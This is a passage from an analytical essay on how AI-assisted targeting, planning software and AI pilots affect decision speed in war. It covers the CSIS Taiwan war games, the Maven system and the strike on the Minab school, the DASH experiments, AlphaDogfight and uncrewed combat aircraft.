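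Decision speed can also determine who fires first. Suppose the two equal fleets, 500 kilometres apart, spot each other at the same moment, and one decides to fire after one minute and the other after 20. With the slower missiles, the quick fleet's salvo lands after 32 minutes, 12 minutes after the other fleet has fired. Each side loses five ships, as if they had fired together. With the faster missiles, the salvo lands after six minutes, and the slow fleet loses half its ships before it fires.

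This is the best case for automating the decision to fire, but its conditions are hard to meet. Both fleets must be within range and detect each other at nearly the same time, and the missiles must be very fast. The fleet that is slower to fire must also fail to react when it detects the incoming salvo. With good early warning, its commander might fire all its missiles at once before they are destroyed, and both fleets would then be under attack.

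### The CSIS Taiwan games

The most detailed public test of a war over Taiwan is a set of war games that CSIS reported in January 2023. The game simulated a Chinese invasion in 2026, and CSIS ran it 24 times with different assumptions. Players moved squadrons of aircraft, groups of warships and submarines around a map of the western Pacific, and rules based on past wars and weapons data determined the results. Each turn represented three and a half days, and most runs covered about three weeks of fighting.

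Three runs used the assumptions the designers thought most likely. China clearly lost two of them, and the third ended in a stalemate that was going against it. When the designers made the assumptions worse for the United States, most runs ended in stalemate, but none in an outright Chinese victory. China won when Taiwan fought alone, and in an extreme scenario in which Japan stayed neutral and barred American aircraft from its bases.

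Even the American victories were expensive. The report gives these average losses:

| Assumptions | US combat aircraft | Japanese combat aircraft | Chinese combat aircraft | US ships | Japanese ships | Chinese ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 270 | 112 | 155 | 17 | 26 | 138 |
| Worse for the United States | 484 | 161 | 327 | 14 | 14 | 113 |
| Better for the United States | 200 | 90 | 18 | 8 | 16 | 129 |

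Some of these figures are inconsistent. In the first row, American and Japanese aircraft losses add up to 382, but the report gives a combined total of 449 in some places and 454 in another. Elsewhere it gives average losses in the same runs as 283 American aircraft and 161 Chinese aircraft. It also gives the number of runs with worse assumptions as 19 in one passage and 18 in another. The exact averages are therefore unreliable, but the inconsistencies don't change the broad picture of hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships lost in a few weeks.

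Missile stocks strongly affected the outcome. The best American weapon against the invasion fleet was the LRASM, a long-range anti-ship missile launched from aircraft. The United States had about 450 of them and used them all within the first week in every run with the most likely assumptions. It then depended on the JASSM-ER, a related missile designed for targets on land, of which it had about 3,650. If the JASSM-ER could also hit moving ships, American bombers quickly destroyed the Chinese fleet from a safe distance. If it couldn't, the campaign took longer and usually ended in stalemate. By the end of the stalemates, China had used all its land-based conventional ballistic missiles and about two-thirds of its long-range cruise missiles.

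Basing was just as important. About 90 percent of the aircraft that the United States, Japan and Taiwan lost were destroyed on the ground, many of them crowded onto a few airfields within reach of Chinese missiles. In many runs China held off attacking Japan to keep it out of the war, while American aircraft gathered there. Waiting helped China, because more aircraft were there when it attacked, and it destroyed hundreds of them.

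The game began with two American carriers near Okinawa, sent there to deter China, and the United States typically lost both within the first turn or two. American losses were lower in runs where the carriers started farther back. Cancian and colleagues recommend against deploying carriers forward in a crisis because they make a tempting target.

China landed far more troops when American forces joined the fighting two weeks late, and made better progress when Taiwan's army was slow to move in the first four days. These delays of days or weeks came from politics, mobilisation and disruption, so targeting software would do little to shorten them. Rushing did not always help either. Two of the most aggressive American teams pushed aircraft forward as fast as they could, lost 774 and 750 of them, and got only a stalemate. The most cautious team lost 392 and also failed. Teams that mixed the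 two approaches did better.

The games cannot show whether deciding in one minute is better than deciding in 20, because players gave orders for half a week at a time. They are also weaker evidence on scouting than on stocks and bases. The rules assumed that both sides would jam and dazzle each other's satellites with moderate success, and no player used missiles to destroy satellites, for fear of losing their own. A war in which one side lost its ability to scout on the first day might turn out very differently.

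### Later games

Other public games support the point about basing but add little on decision speed. Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick described one, covering the first six days of a war, in a written statement to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. China landed more than 30,000 troops in the first three days, with considerable losses. Most American forces near Taiwan survived because they had advanced defences at their bases and had spread out, rather than crowding onto airfields as in the CSIS runs. Players had time for only two moves, and the organisers did not intend the game as a prediction.

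China might also choose a slower kind of pressure. *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (Peck, 2025) reports that energy was the weakest part of Taiwan's resistance in a later CSIS game about a blockade. *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an exercise about cyberattacks that would disrupt civilian life and pressure Taiwan's government without starting an open war. Faster missile launches would help little in either situation, and Taiwan would need fuel reserves and working power stations more.

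### Does the faster decider win?

Supporters of faster decisions can fairly say that war games in which each turn covers half a week leave out the moments when minutes matter. A fleet may see an enemy carrier clearly only once before clouds, jamming or decoys hide it again. If the fleet's staff debates for 20 minutes, the sighting will be out of date, and an enemy with very fast missiles may destroy the fleet before it can fire. Software that checks the sighting and prepares the salvo in advance could let the fleet win an exchange it would otherwise narrowly lose.

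The reply is that the fleet that sees the other first and still has missiles left will usually win, even if its staff is slower. If the slower fleet in the earlier example with fast missiles finds its enemy 25 minutes before the enemy finds it, it can spend 20 minutes deciding and its missiles will still land just before the enemy first sights it. A quick decision doesn't help a fleet that has no long-range missiles left.

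The reply is the stronger argument when a campaign lasts weeks. Ukraine's war at sea also suggests that finding ships and having weapons that can reach them matter more than having the better fleet. CSIS's *The Future of Seapower* reports that Ukraine, without a conventional navy, has sunk or destroyed eight major Russian surface ships, six with long-range missiles and two with drones. The Hoover Institution's *The Surface Fleet* argues that trends in scouting and strike weapons have put the future of large warships, including carriers, in doubt. Decision speed matters most when two well-armed fleets with very fast missiles find each other at about the same time.

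Even there, a decision-support system might save most of the time that full automation would, and still leave a commander a minute or so to approve or refuse the launch. A minute may be enough to notice that the supposed carrier is a decoy or a merchant ship, depending on what else the commander can check. A machine that fired without approval would save that minute too, but with the slower missile this would shorten the time from sighting to arrival by only about 3 percent.

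The largest first-strike advantage in the CSIS games came from attacking aircraft parked in the open, which are easy to find and cannot shoot back. Shelters and extra airfields would reduce that advantage without speeding up anyone's decisions. If the aircraft were in shelters, China would have to aim a separate missile at each one, instead of destroying several with one warhead that scatters small bombs. One set of assumptions in the games added 400 hardened shelters in Japan, at an estimated cost of $2.4 billion.

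## AI-assisted targeting: Maven and the Air Force planning experiments

A headquarters planning air strikes usually has more time than a ship's crew under missile attack but far more targets to deal with, so its main problem is tempo. The Pentagon's main software for raising tempo is the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system. People still order the strikes. American forces used Maven throughout their 2026 air campaign against Iran. They struck 13,000 targets in 38 days and hit a primary school on the first day.

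### How Maven works

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Satellites posed the same problem on a larger scale. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, then became the main contractor. The system had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and may now have 80,000.

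To find an enemy missile launcher parked behind a warehouse, Maven first gathers data such as drone video, satellite images, radar returns, intercepted signals and written reports. In 2024 U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition software searches the pictures and draws a yellow box around anything that resembles a target. An analyst then accepts or rejects each identification.

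If the analyst accepts it, a user can select the launcher as a target. An algorithm then ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it, comparing how soon each could strike, how far away it is and how much fuel it would need. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through drone or satellite feeds. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the system can also review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

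Much of the time saved comes from reducing the handovers that General Jumper complained about a generation ago. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that analysts spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Putting everything on one screen saves time even if the software never recommends a target.

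Language models let staff question the data in ordinary English. They can summarise intelligence reports, look for patterns across thousands of detections, suggest courses of action, and list targets by type and importance. They also help staff apply the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, which is slow work. Anthropic's model Claude provided these functions before a contract dispute led the Pentagon to order its removal. An official at the US satellite intelligence agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing which steps the official was timing.

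### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known evidence for Maven comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The earlier cell had the support of more than 2,000 staff.

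The comparison is between an exercise and a war. The 2003 staff had to deal with real weather, real casualties and an enemy who was trying to hide, using the computers and networks of the time. Twenty years of ordinary improvements would have reduced the number of people needed, even without AI. The two headcounts may also have been made differently, since the 20 are the members of a cell, while the 2,000 seem to include people who supported one. The quoted assessment doesn't give an error rate for either group, so it is evidence about output rather than accuracy.

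Even a tenfold saving, rather than a hundredfold one, would matter to a force with more targets than staff. But other headquarters may struggle to repeat it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied the similar jobs of supplying ammunition to artillery units and planning daily air sorties. The sortie planning now runs on a 72-hour cycle. CSET concluded that the main obstacle was access to data, not writing the software. Units keep much of the necessary information in PowerPoint slides or spreadsheets of their own design. The XVIII Airborne Corps made progress by having soldiers and software engineers develop the tools together.

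### The DASH experiments

The Air Force has run a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) to measure more directly what planning software can do. Six companies and one military team built tools for each of the second and third rounds, held in Las Vegas in the summer and autumn of 2025.

| Experiment | Task | People | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2 | Choose weapons for known targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, not all workable |
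| DASH-3 | Plan a whole course of action | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans valid | Under a minute, 97% valid for the best tool |

The DASH-2 timings come from a speech by Major General Robert Claude, reported in Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. By those timings, the software wrote about 400 times as many plans per minute as people did. Its mistakes were subtle, such as choosing a sensor that did not suit the weather. Developers had two weeks to build the tools, and Claude expected later versions to make fewer errors. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software was about as accurate as people, and two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

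Somebody has to check those solutions. Suppose an officer needs two minutes for each plan. Checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff needed to write three. If the officer stops at the first sound plan, and seven in ten are sound (the rate the Air Force gives for one tool before a correction), the search takes about three minutes on average, which is still a large saving. Checking all 6,000 would take 200 hours, so most would be of no use unless software could reliably discard the bad ones.

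The problems in DASH-3 were harder. Participants from the United States, Canada and Britain had to plan air strikes, redirect aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigate a strange radio signal and protect a drifting Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account by Henley, gives the 97 and 48 percent figures and quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, as saying the team saw no "hallucinations", or made-up answers.

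Ohlund acknowledged that the test was hard for the human planners. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, he said the organisers had deliberately put people under stress and taken them outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing, including tables of missile and jammer performance, and people forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure. They also worked on an unclassified imitation of the networks they knew.

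The software's time of under a minute does not include the work people did to help it. The company behind the best tool had cleaned the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative parts of the briefing in a form that the program could use. In a war, staff would have to repeat this work whenever the information changed. Organisers also added weather by hand, as announcements that an airfield had closed or a flight was late, which matters because weather had caused problems for the software in DASH-2.

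The comparison is also between the best of several tools and typical people. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with the average team. The Air Force, which wants these tools for its own command network, wrote the problems and judged the answers. The judges counted a plan as valid if they thought it would work, which is a weaker test than having an opponent try to defeat it.

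Even so, a staff in a real war may well face unfamiliar problems while tired and short of specialists, and a program that stores every missile's range would help. One participant described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a starting point. But Ohlund also said that no tool was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If all 13 took equally long, eliminating this one would save less than 8 percent of the time.

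The Air Force planned further rounds for 2026. Their results would be more convincing with experienced crews on their usual systems, changing weather, and outside judges who did not know which plans came from software.

### The Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven, according to CSIS. The total reached 13,000 in 38 days, including more than 2,000 command posts and related sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that classified use of Maven rose by 89 percent from one month to the next (*'Insatiable appetite' for AI*).

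Software was only one reason for these numbers. A thousand strikes in a day also require aircraft and missiles within range, and American databases had listed some of the targets for years. The pace then slowed. CSET cites a briefing on March 11, the twelfth day, that put the total at 5,500, or about 460 a day. The remaining 7,500 took 26 days, or about 290 a day. The force may have run low on worthwhile targets or suitable weapons, or it may have needed fewer strikes, and faster planning would not have changed any of that.

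### The school in Minab

On the first day, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). In a July letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited a higher reported toll of at least 175 and wrote that the strike, if confirmed, would be the worst American civilian-casualty incident since 1991.

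The building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016 somebody fenced it off, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt, as Just Security recounts. By 2026 public satellite images showed that it was a school. But according to a preliminary finding that the New York Times (2026) reported on March 11, the Defense Intelligence Agency still coded it as part of the base, and CENTCOM officers used that old entry to create the coordinates for the strike.

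At least one American analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019, according to Bloomberg's later investigation, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The Decoder reports that nobody involved in the strike saw the analyst's note. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that CENTCOM staff also bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

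AI's role in the error is less clear, and the published evidence has changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) summarises a similar account that former officials gave Semafor. In May, Klare called AI's role unclear but also reported that the school had got onto an AI-generated target list without adequate supervision.

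On September 18, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review had listed overreliance on AI among a series of preventable failures. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) gives a fuller summary; it appeared in a partisan newsletter but attributes the details to Bloomberg. Staff had used Maven to cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some at CENTCOM expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

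These accounts can be reconciled. People entered the wrong label and failed to correct it, and no public evidence indicates that image-recognition software mistook children for soldiers. Maven could still have contributed by making a very fast campaign possible and by giving its users false confidence that a person or a system had checked the label. That false confidence would be a form of automation bias, in which people take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong. Gettysburg's crew made a similar mistake when it relied on an identification system without knowing that the system was failing.

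The evidence for Maven's role in the strike remains second-hand. CENTCOM received the investigators' findings in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the government had neither published them nor directly accepted blame. In September the Pentagon told Bloomberg that its inquiry was continuing.

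The pressure to move fast came from an order to hit a very large number of places at once, not from the target itself. The target was a school, which could not move, and the mistake in the database was years old. Planners could argue that mobile launchers and aircraft would scatter without a fast opening, but they could have struck those first and spent another day checking the fixed buildings.

Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff, who helped check targets, by about 90 percent, and the team at CENTCOM had shrunk from ten people to one, according to the same Bloomberg account. None of the civilian-protection staff reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

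Witnesses told Congress on September 16 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). This was apparently the hearing that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission announced as *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, with witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others. The Minab strike supports their warning, because it went through a human targeting process and a rule that only required someone to click "approve" would not have changed the outcome.

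### Where the bottleneck moves

A targeting process can go no faster than its slowest step. Suppose new software lets a headquarters propose 20 times as many targets a day without changing any other step.

| Step | Targets a day before | Targets a day after |
|---|---|---|
| Find and propose | 100 | 2,000 |
| Verify | 200 | 200 |
| Legal review | 300 | 300 |
| Aircraft and munitions | 400 | 400 |

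The 20-fold improvement only doubles the number of targets the headquarters could strike, from 100 a day to 200. To reach 400, it would have to double its verification capacity and increase its legal review capacity by a third, or spend less time checking each target. A commander can shorten the checks in an afternoon, but hiring and training analysts takes months.

The longer the target list, the more bad targets get through when checks are shortened. If one in a hundred proposed targets rests on outdated information, a campaign of 13,000 will include 130 bad ones. A check that catches nine out of ten of these errors would let 13 through, while a hurried check that catches only half would let 65 through.

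Legal review is hard to speed up for a related reason. A lawyer must judge whether the target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and both answers depend on the same facts analysts are supposed to verify. Software can find the relevant rules and prepare a file, but that doesn't help the lawyer if the file lists a school as a barracks. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether AI had played any part in legal determinations in Iran, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*.

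Faster planning cannot make up for a shortage of munitions. In the CSIS Taiwan games, quicker targeting would have used up the small American stock of anti-ship missiles even sooner, though it might also have sent more of them to the right ships.

A supporter of Maven can reply, with good reason, that software should do more of the checking. A program could compare the date of every target file with recent satellite pictures, and at Minab it would probably have found a sports field where the file showed part of a base. Stanley argues that people and machines make different mistakes and can catch each other's. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies, according to the Bloomberg account. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes civilian protection as a new focus for the company. Such a check still needs access to the right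 data, and the analyst's 2019 note was in a different system.

### Lindsay's argument about institutions

*Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by the Georgia Tech political scientist Jon Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb, gives a more general explanation of why these problems keep appearing around the software. It treats AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction, broadly meaning filling in missing information. A program predicts that a shape is a launcher, or that a certain aircraft could reach it in time. But a decision also needs data to predict from, and judgment about which outcomes are worth having and which mistakes are worth risking. When the cost of prediction falls, data and judgment become more valuable because they now limit what an organisation can do.

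Institutions supply much of both. A bank can automate fraud detection because it has standard records, settled rules and a fairly clear idea of what counts as a loss. Armed forces have such conditions in parts of their work, such as maintenance and personnel records, but much less in combat, where information is patchy, commanders disagree about aims and the enemy tries to spoil the data. Lindsay argues in a later article, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, that commercial AI depends on a peaceful institutional order that war tends to destroy.

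The argument fits Maven and DASH well. The best tool in DASH-3 had a team to prepare its data, and the XVIII Airborne Corps had engineers working beside its soldiers. At Minab, the prediction that the missiles could hit the coordinates was correct, but the record of what stood there was wrong, and so was the judgment about how much checking an opening-day target needed.

The argument's view of data is easier to dispute than its view of judgment. Language models can read slides and untidy spreadsheets that older software could not, so an armed force may no longer need such orderly records before it can automate. The models could also search old reports for notes like the one about the school. Better models reduce the institutional work, but somebody must still connect the databases and give the model permission to read them, and commanders must still decide how certain they need to be before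 they fire.

Lindsay's argument shows only that the benefits of automation in war will be uneven, not that automation will fail. A force with clean data and well-trained staff might gain a great deal from the same program that leads a careless force into mistakes. Ship defence is a partial exception to Lindsay's pessimism about automation in combat because the task is narrow.

### What carries over to China or Russia

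Iran could do little to stop American satellites from watching its territory or carrying orders to the aircraft above it, but China has missiles that can destroy satellites, spacecraft that can approach them in orbit, and jammers. *When the orbital layer is the kill chain*, an opinion piece in The Space Review, points out that Maven depends on imaging satellites to see targets, communications satellites to move the data and GPS to guide the weapons. Maven also uses ground radar and written reports, so the article goes too far in claiming that Maven would have nothing to process without satellites. But it would lose much of its current information, and if users did not notice, it could keep producing seemingly reliable target lists from old images. An enemy could then cause errors like the one at Minab without tampering with the software.

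Besides jamming, China and Russia can move missile launchers between shelters, keep radars switched off and put out decoys that look real from above. Image recognition may help analysts find a real launcher among the decoys, but a program trained on pictures of past targets can also consistently misidentify a new decoy. If the United States lacks enough sensors to look again from another angle, a higher tempo would mainly use up its missiles faster.

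Both countries could also attack the headquarters and the computers. Stanley said in May that keeping up with the demand for computing power worried him more than the adversary did, which is a reasonable priority when the enemy cannot hit the data centres. Apart from any effect on speed, a smaller staff would be safer against an enemy that can, because twenty people with laptops can move and hide much more easily than 2,000, provided that they can work when the network fails.

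The Iranian experience therefore applies best to fixed targets at the start of a war, such as airfields, ports and command bunkers, and less well to moving ships and launchers after several days of jamming. Maven's record in Iran supports the planners' second premise, that targets outnumber staff, but the remedy there was decision support. That record gives no reason to let a machine order the strike, because human approval did not limit the tempo.

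Planning software's effect on the advantage of striking first depends on when the software is most useful. A force that can prepare a thousand attacks for the opening day gains most by launching them while its satellites still work and the enemy's aircraft are still at their bases. This gives the enemy a reason to attack the force's satellites and networks first. But the software could also make waiting safer if it helped a force recover after being hit. One of the DASH-3 problems, for example, was finding somewhere for aircraft to land when their home base had been damaged.

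## AI pilots and uncrewed combat aircraft

Pilots in a close turning fight have even less time to react than a ship's crew facing a sea-skimming missile. Software can already fly such a fight, and it has easily beaten an expert pilot in a simulator. But the uncrewed jets the US Air Force is now buying carry missiles meant for much longer ranges, and under current plans a person will order every shot.

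### AlphaDogfight

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, picked eight teams to write programs that could fly an F-16 in a simulated dogfight, a close-range fight in which each pilot tries to aim a gun at the other. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the three rounds, held between November 2019 and August 2020. In the last round, a program from the small company Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin's program 16–4. It then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, known only by the call sign Banger, 5–0. Lockheed's program also beat a graduate of the same elite instructor course as Banger 5–0, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), so Heron's design was not the only one that could beat a highly trained pilot.

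Heron used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. According to *DARPA*, Aviation Week's report on the final, Heron trained on at least 4 billion examples in fights against 102 other programs.

The program controlled the whole aircraft and always had exact data on the position and movement of both jets, which no real fighter has. A jet could do damage just by pointing its nose at the enemy, so the program did not have to learn when to fire. The simulation also left out the American training rules that forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other or to take nearly head-on shots. Both sides routinely broke these limits, but Banger had spent years learning to respect them and said that the program exploited this.

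Banger, the human pilot, sat in a chair with a virtual-reality headset and had the unrealistic advantage of feeling none of the high g-forces of a real turning fight.

### Why software does well at close range

The simulated gun was a cone one degree wide and 3,000 feet (914 metres) long. If one degree is the full width, the cone is about 16 metres across at the far end, roughly the length of an F-16. An aircraft crossing that point at 200 metres a second moves 50 metres in a quarter of a second, about the time a person needs to react to something unexpected. Good pilots anticipate the other aircraft's path instead of just reacting, but they lose the shot if they predict it wrongly.

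Fast reactions were only part of the explanation. Among the programs, precision seems to have mattered more than how often they acted. Heron's program adjusted its controls about ten times a second, while many of its rivals seemed to do so about 50 times a second. Its lead developer credited smooth control and planning the jet's path three seconds ahead, which kept the nose on the target for longer.

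Software also doesn't tire or faint. In a hard turn, a pilot may weigh nine times as much as usual and must strain to keep blood in the brain. The F-16's structure has a similar limit, so a program cannot turn that jet much harder than a fit pilot can, but it can sustain hard turns for longer. Designers could build an uncrewed jet to withstand tighter turns, but strengthening the structure would add weight and cost.

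### The X-62A

DARPA next tested its AI programs in a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that engineers can make fly like other planes. *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (DARPA, 2023) reports that AI first flew the jet in December 2022. In September 2023 the X-62A, under AI control, flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The teams started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their combined speed, they would have closed the remaining distance in little more than a second.

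Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the AI but never had to during the dogfights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The programme made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights. These flights are good evidence that a learned program can fly safely close to another jet, but poorer evidence that it can win a dogfight, since officials did not tell The Washington Times (2024) who had won.

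Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, gave a clearer account of the result after riding in the X-62A in May 2024. Three versions of the AI flew in 10 to 12 situations against a pilot with 2,000 to 3,000 hours' experience. Kendall called it "roughly an even fight" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In F-16 Dogfight, AI and Human Pilots Are 'Roughly an Even Fight'* and thought the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot. That is impressive for such a new technology, but well short of 5–0. The difference may come from the safety rules, the use of real aircraft or the different programs, but about a dozen fights are too few to tell which.

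The Air Force later disclosed that the two jets had been sending each other data throughout the 2023 dogfight, according to TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI 'Brain'*. This gave the AI help it would not have in a war, because an enemy would not report its position.

The Air Force began to address this in April 2026. Over eight flights, AI used an infrared sensor to find and intercept a real T-38 training jet 27 times, according to Lockheed Martin (2026), which makes the sensor. An infrared sensor detects heat and sends out no signal, so it can find some stealthy aircraft without revealing itself, and radio jamming does not affect it. The tests involved no weapons and ended with the AI-flown jet in position to attack. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) reports that a radar for the X-62A was still to come.

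Software can also enforce the safety limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a program on the X-62A that continually checks whether a standard recovery manoeuvre would still keep the jet within its limits on height, area and turning force. As the margin shrinks, the program mixes more of that manoeuvre into the pilot's commands, until it takes over completely. In five flights a human pilot tried to break the limits, and the program stopped them every time. The method can also supervise an AI pilot, though these flights did not test that. It limits where the jet flies and how hard it turns, but does not check whether the pilot has picked the right target.

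### Combat at long range

DARPA chose dogfighting largely because it was a well-defined problem on which pilots could learn to trust AI. Fighting beyond visual range has gradually become the main form of air combat since the Vietnam War, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024). In such a fight, a pilot fires a guided missile at an aircraft that may be visible only to a sensor.

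If two jets fly towards each other at 300 metres a second each, the distance between them shrinks by 600 metres every second. If a pilot takes ten seconds to decide what to do, the jets will be 6 kilometres closer by then.

| Distance at first detection | Distance after ten seconds | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 94 km | 6% |
| 40 km | 34 km | 15% |
| 10 km | 4 km | 60% |
| 6 km | 0 km | 100% |

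The delay hardly matters at 100 kilometres, but at 6 kilometres the jets meet before the pilot decides. Suppose one jet is stealthy and detects the other at 120 kilometres, but cannot be detected itself until 60. Its pilot has 100 seconds before the other side detects it. If both jets carry missiles with a range of 80 kilometres, the stealthy jet's pilot must spend the first 67 of those seconds waiting to come within range. The other pilot cannot fire during the 100 seconds, however quickly they decide, because they have not detected a target.

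Missile reach has a similar effect. If both jets detect each other at 120 kilometres, a missile that reaches 100 kilometres instead of 80 lets its owner fire 33 seconds earlier. Deciding ten seconds faster could determine the winner only if the two sides had nearly equal sensors, stealth and missiles, or if something hid both jets until they were close.

A missile's range also changes during the fight. It goes farther when fired from a fast, high aircraft, and may fall short if the target turns and runs. Software can help a pilot judge this. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) describes work with a Brazilian Air Force simulator, including programs that learn to estimate where a missile can hit. The simulator is also used to train AI pilots. It includes radars, data links and missiles, so it is closer to modern combat than AlphaDogfight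 was.

Reaction time becomes critical again once a missile is on its way. A pilot who notices a missile 10 kilometres away, closing at 1,000 metres a second, has ten seconds to escape. Lockheed Martin has tested AI for evading missiles on the X-62A, and Army Recognition suggests that crewed fighters might one day use it to make evasive turns that the pilot has authorised in advance. Evasion is an attractive use of machine speed because a wrong turn may waste fuel or spoil an attack but doesn't shoot down a friendly aircraft.

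### The collaborative combat aircraft

The Air Force's main purchase is the collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet meant to fly with crewed fighters. There are two types, Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury and General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance. (The Y marks a prototype.) The Fury carries its missiles under its wings, while the Vengeance can carry them inside, which makes it harder to detect on radar.

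In July 2026 a Fury fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert. The AIM-120 is an American medium-range air-to-air missile that can hit targets beyond visual range. Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) reports that the missile was inert and the target existed only as data. Anduril told TWZ that its software took in the target's track, an operator ordered the attack and the aircraft fired. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that a Vengeance fired its first AIM-120 on November 30, from its internal bay and also at a digital target.

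These tests show that an operator's order can reach the aircraft and release a missile safely, but not whether the aircraft can find an enemy and hit it. Australia's MQ-28A Ghost Bat went further in one respect in December 2025 by destroying a real target drone with an AIM-120 (Defense-Aerospace, *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera*, 2025), though the drone did not fight back.

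The Air Force is buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) before all the testing is complete. In June 2026 it awarded production contracts for the aircraft and contracts for the software that will fly the missions (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). By the end of July the first Fury built in Ohio had left the production line, and General Atomics had begun manufacturing its aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*). The Air Force now wants at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). That is more than it had recently planned, but in 2024 the Associated Press reported plans for more than 1,000 uncrewed warplanes, with the first operating by 2028. The Air Force now hopes to field the first by 2030.

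### Who orders the shot, and what happens if the link fails

According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons". Only a human operator may decide to release a weapon, and the aircraft can then carry out the steps of firing by itself "within pilot-defined parameters". F-22 pilots will probably be the first to operate CCA from the air, and one has already directed a larger stand-in drone, the MQ-20, from the cockpit, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*.

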